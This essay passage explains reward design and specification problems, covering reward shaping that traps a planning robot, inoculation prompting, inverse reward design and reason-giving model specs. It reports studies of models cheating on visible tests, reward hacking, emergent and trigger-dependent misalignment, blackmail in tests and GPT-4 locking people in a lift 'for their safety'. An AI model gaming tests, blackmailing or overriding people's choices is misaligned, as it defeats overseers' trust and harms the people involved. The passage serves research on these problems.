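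Because one dissenter among five judges counts as a split, small individual differences can produce frequent splits. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, the panel would split in about half of all cases. He and colleagues also found that telling the judges how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement. Their other remedy is to rewrite a rule until interpreters agree about it, with a penalty for undesirable changes such as straying too far from the original. Without the penalty, the rewriting could produce agreement by substituting an unrelated rule that is easy to judge, such as one requiring every response to contain the letter "e".

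### Fitting the form to the agent's limits

The second strategy builds on results like those of Sorg and colleagues, whose simulated bird found more worms with a tuned reward than with the designer's own. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a version in which a teacher watches how a learner's policy changes and keeps redesigning the reward to suit it. If the teacher stops watching, the last reward may no longer suit the agent.

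The earlier example of the robot three steps from the shelf shows how this goes wrong. Delivering the parcel earns 5 points and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that plans only one or two steps ahead can't foresee the delivery, so the designer adds 2 points for every step towards the shelf and nothing for a step away. The robot now walks straight to the shelf and delivers the parcel.

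Then the designer upgrades it to plan three steps ahead. When it is one step from the shelf, it compares two plans:

- Deliver now, which earns 2 + 5 = 7.
- Step back, step forward again and then deliver, which earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 7 = 7.47.

The agent steps back, returns to the same choice, and steps back again, so it never delivers. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because the plan always has time for another step back. An unlimited planner would also go back and forth forever, since doing so is worth 9.47.

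| Steps planned ahead | Delivery reward only | With 2 points per step towards the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | Wanders until it happens to come closer | Delivers |
| Three or more | Delivers | Never delivers |

The upgrade makes the robot worse at its job at exactly the planning depth where it no longer needs the extra reward. The alcove described earlier had the opposite effect, trapping robots that planned fewer than nine steps ahead and leaving the rest unharmed. The effects differ because the alcove's potential left the optimal policy unchanged, while the points per step changed it. A misleading hint in an equivalent reward stops mattering once an agent plans far enough ahead, but a flaw in a non-equivalent reward may affect only agents that plan further.

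The ideal potential described earlier, which scores each state by its best available return, suits planners of every depth. But calculating it requires solving the task first, which is usually what the robot was built to do. A designer who instead tunes a reward to a weak agent should record which agent it was for, and test the reward on a deeper planner before upgrading the agent.

Tuning also requires an accurate model of the agent. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study a designer who can add a limited amount of reward to steer someone else's agent, such as a network defender who uses decoys to lure an attacker. Suppose a visiting robot earns 5 points in the back corridor and 3 in the front, and the building's owner wants it in the front. Adding 2 points to the front produces a tie, and the plan fails completely if the robot breaks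 the tie in favour of the back or registers the extra reward as 1.9. Adding 2.5 leaves a margin of half a point for such errors.

Wu and colleagues prove that a solution with a margin exists if the designer could get the best result without spending the whole budget, assuming ties go the designer's way. The margin also protects against agents that sometimes choose a slightly worse action. It doesn't protect against a change like the planning upgrade, where the agent discovers a plan that the designer left out of the calculation.

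### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a clear example of choosing words to suit a learner. A developer trains a model on examples or rewards that encourage some bad behaviour, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that behaviour, and leaves the instruction out at test time. Prompts with and without the instruction aren't logically equivalent, because the instruction changes what the model has been told to do. But the training answers or rewards are the same in both cases.

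Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models to imitate flawed answers in four settings. In one, every answer was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. Models trained with an added instruction that the code should work only on the provided test case cheated less and solved more problems once the instruction was removed. In the other three settings, the method reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

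Prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The remedy is also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective against excessive agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), another paper with the same main title, suggests an explanation. In a simple experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so there was less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. As with the forty doors that all had the same code, the training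 data fitted more than one rule. Both "answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" were consistent with it, and the instruction made the second easier to learn.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was much weaker when the training prompt described the assistant as malicious, or said that its code often contains subtle errors. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors didn't work, so the reduction here depended on what the prompt said.

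Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the method also worked in reinforcement learning on real training tasks. Models still learned to exploit flaws in the reward, but a prompt that called this acceptable stopped them from becoming misaligned more broadly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a model on this message before reinforcement learning would give the same protection. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They then rewarded the model for passing faulty tests on 103 programming problems.

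The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. After reinforcement learning, however, its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs. Models that had learned to cheat with no protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models given an inoculation prompt but no documents scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

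Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break an existing association between cheating and bad character. In a control experiment, documents that instead created a new association by linking cheating to judging actions by their consequences did shape what the model learned from the same training. Neither the documents' failure nor the prompt's success is settled. The study covers one model and one training environment, much more document training might work better, and Jose and Stastny mention a replication by other researchers in which the prompt brought no measurable benefit.

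There is also evidence that the prompt can hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. When asked its name in the format of the 90 answers, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs when the model was tested without an instruction. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite.

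The models had apparently tied the behaviour to the form of the sentence rather than to what it asks for. The effect varied widely between runs, and with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only sentences very close to that prompt triggered the behaviour. Training a model on its own answers, or including written reasoning in the training data, also reduced such triggers but did not reliably remove them.

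Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers after other common remedies. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. This model would have passed an invariance test that used only ordinary questions. To catch the problem, the door test would need scenes and phrases that resemble the robot's training data, including phrases that mean the opposite of those in the data.

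### Treating a stated reward as evidence

An agent can treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants, as the robot did earlier with the wording of its rule. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They point out that Sorg and colleagues studied bounded agents, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* addresses a bounded designer, who writes a reward with certain situations in mind and overlooks others.

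The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they were thinking about:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that environment, and β represents how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' theorem to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the stated reward.

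In the main example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, then sends it somewhere with lava. The stated reward gives lava a value of 0. Suppose the true value is either 0 or −6, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 50%. The designer's environment had no lava, so the stated reward would have produced equally good behaviour there in either case. The stated 0 is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and the probabilities stay at 50%.

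The robot's choice of route still depends on how it plans under uncertainty. Suppose it loses 5 points for time if it crosses the lava and 9 if it goes round, and there is a 50% chance that lava carries a further penalty of 6. Crossing then loses 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 points on average, so a robot that maximises its expected reward crosses. In the worse case crossing loses 11 points, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason.

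In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only unfamiliar sensor readings. It had more difficulty avoiding lava when a classifier had already labelled each patch of ground as one of the familiar types.

One can also infer from the formula that two rewards lead the robot to the same conclusions if they produce the same behaviour in the designer's environment, however different the rewards look. This is because the stated reward affects the robot's conclusions only through that behaviour. But the robot needs to know which environment the designer had in mind and how the designer expected it to respond to a reward.

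Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. The method also needs a list of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one, and it has to solve many planning problems to compare them. In some later work, the designer provides more input. In 2018, Sören Mindermann and others had the agent choose informative questions in which the designer compares several candidate rewards. In the same year, Ellis Ratner and others let designers write a separate reward for each environment and inferred a common reward from them. People found this faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the results were better. This is a form of redundant specification in which the rewards needn't be equivalent, because each only has to be right in its own environment.

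### Specifications that give reasons

Developers of language models have moved in a similar direction by explaining their rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explains why the model should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* tells its models to follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, and it now treats an instruction as usually the clearest signal of what someone wants, much as inverse reward design treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

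Giving the reason for a rule should reduce some kinds of sensitivity to wording. If the door rule ends with "so that fire can't spread", shutting the door is better than silencing the alarm, whichever version of the rule comes first. The reason breaks the tie between the two actions and directs the agent's attention to the fire. But it wouldn't help an agent that has run out of computing time, and the reason could itself be worded differently.

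Interpreting a rule by its purpose can also produce strange results. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. When the scenario included a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, GPT-4 chose to lock a couple in the lift for their own safety.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means. Training on examples of the right action reduced misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%, while examples that also showed good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A smaller set of conversations, in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas, worked as well and carried over better to other tests.

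They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, with a different model and different documents, the effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Together with the findings of Jose and Stastny, this suggests that a model can learn to repeat a reason without the reason governing what it learns next.

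These experiments measure how often models misbehave. There seems to be no published test of whether giving reasons makes responses to equivalent wordings more alike. The developer could test this by running the door test with the rules alone, with the reason added, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length added instead. If reasons help, excess flips should fall when the reason is added but not when the irrelevant sentence is added.

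### The designer's own limits

Designers aren't logically omniscient either. Someone may approve the shut rule and then object to the silence rule, because it seems to let the robot switch off a fire alarm. The shut rule permits this too, since an open door with the alarm off doesn't violate it. A robot that treats the rules alike can't respect both the approval and the objection. The sensible response is to tell the designer that the rules are equivalent and ask what they want. They may well want a stronger rule, such as "if there is a fire, shut the door and leave the alarm on".

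Long specifications make such oversights hard to avoid. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that force a choice between values in a specification. They found thousands of cases where its principles contradicted each other or were open to different readings.

Invariance stops being desirable when instructions are contradictory. If two principles make incompatible demands in some situation, no response satisfies both, so the set of acceptable responses is empty. On the possible-worlds picture, every impossible demand has this same content, so "be honest and lie" is equivalent to "shut the door and leave it open". An agent that treated equivalent instructions alike would have to respond to both in the same way. A useful agent has to use the wording to work out which part of a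 contradictory instruction matters most, or at least what to ask about.

Designers can catch some of these problems by reviewing the actions a rule permits as well as its wording. For the shut rule, a program could list the easiest ways to satisfy it when the alarm is on and the door is open. These might be shutting the door, silencing the alarm and cutting the alarm's power. A designer who would never have derived the silence rule can see at once that the last two are unacceptable. However, the program can list only actions it has been given, so it may need updating whenever the robot gains a new ability.
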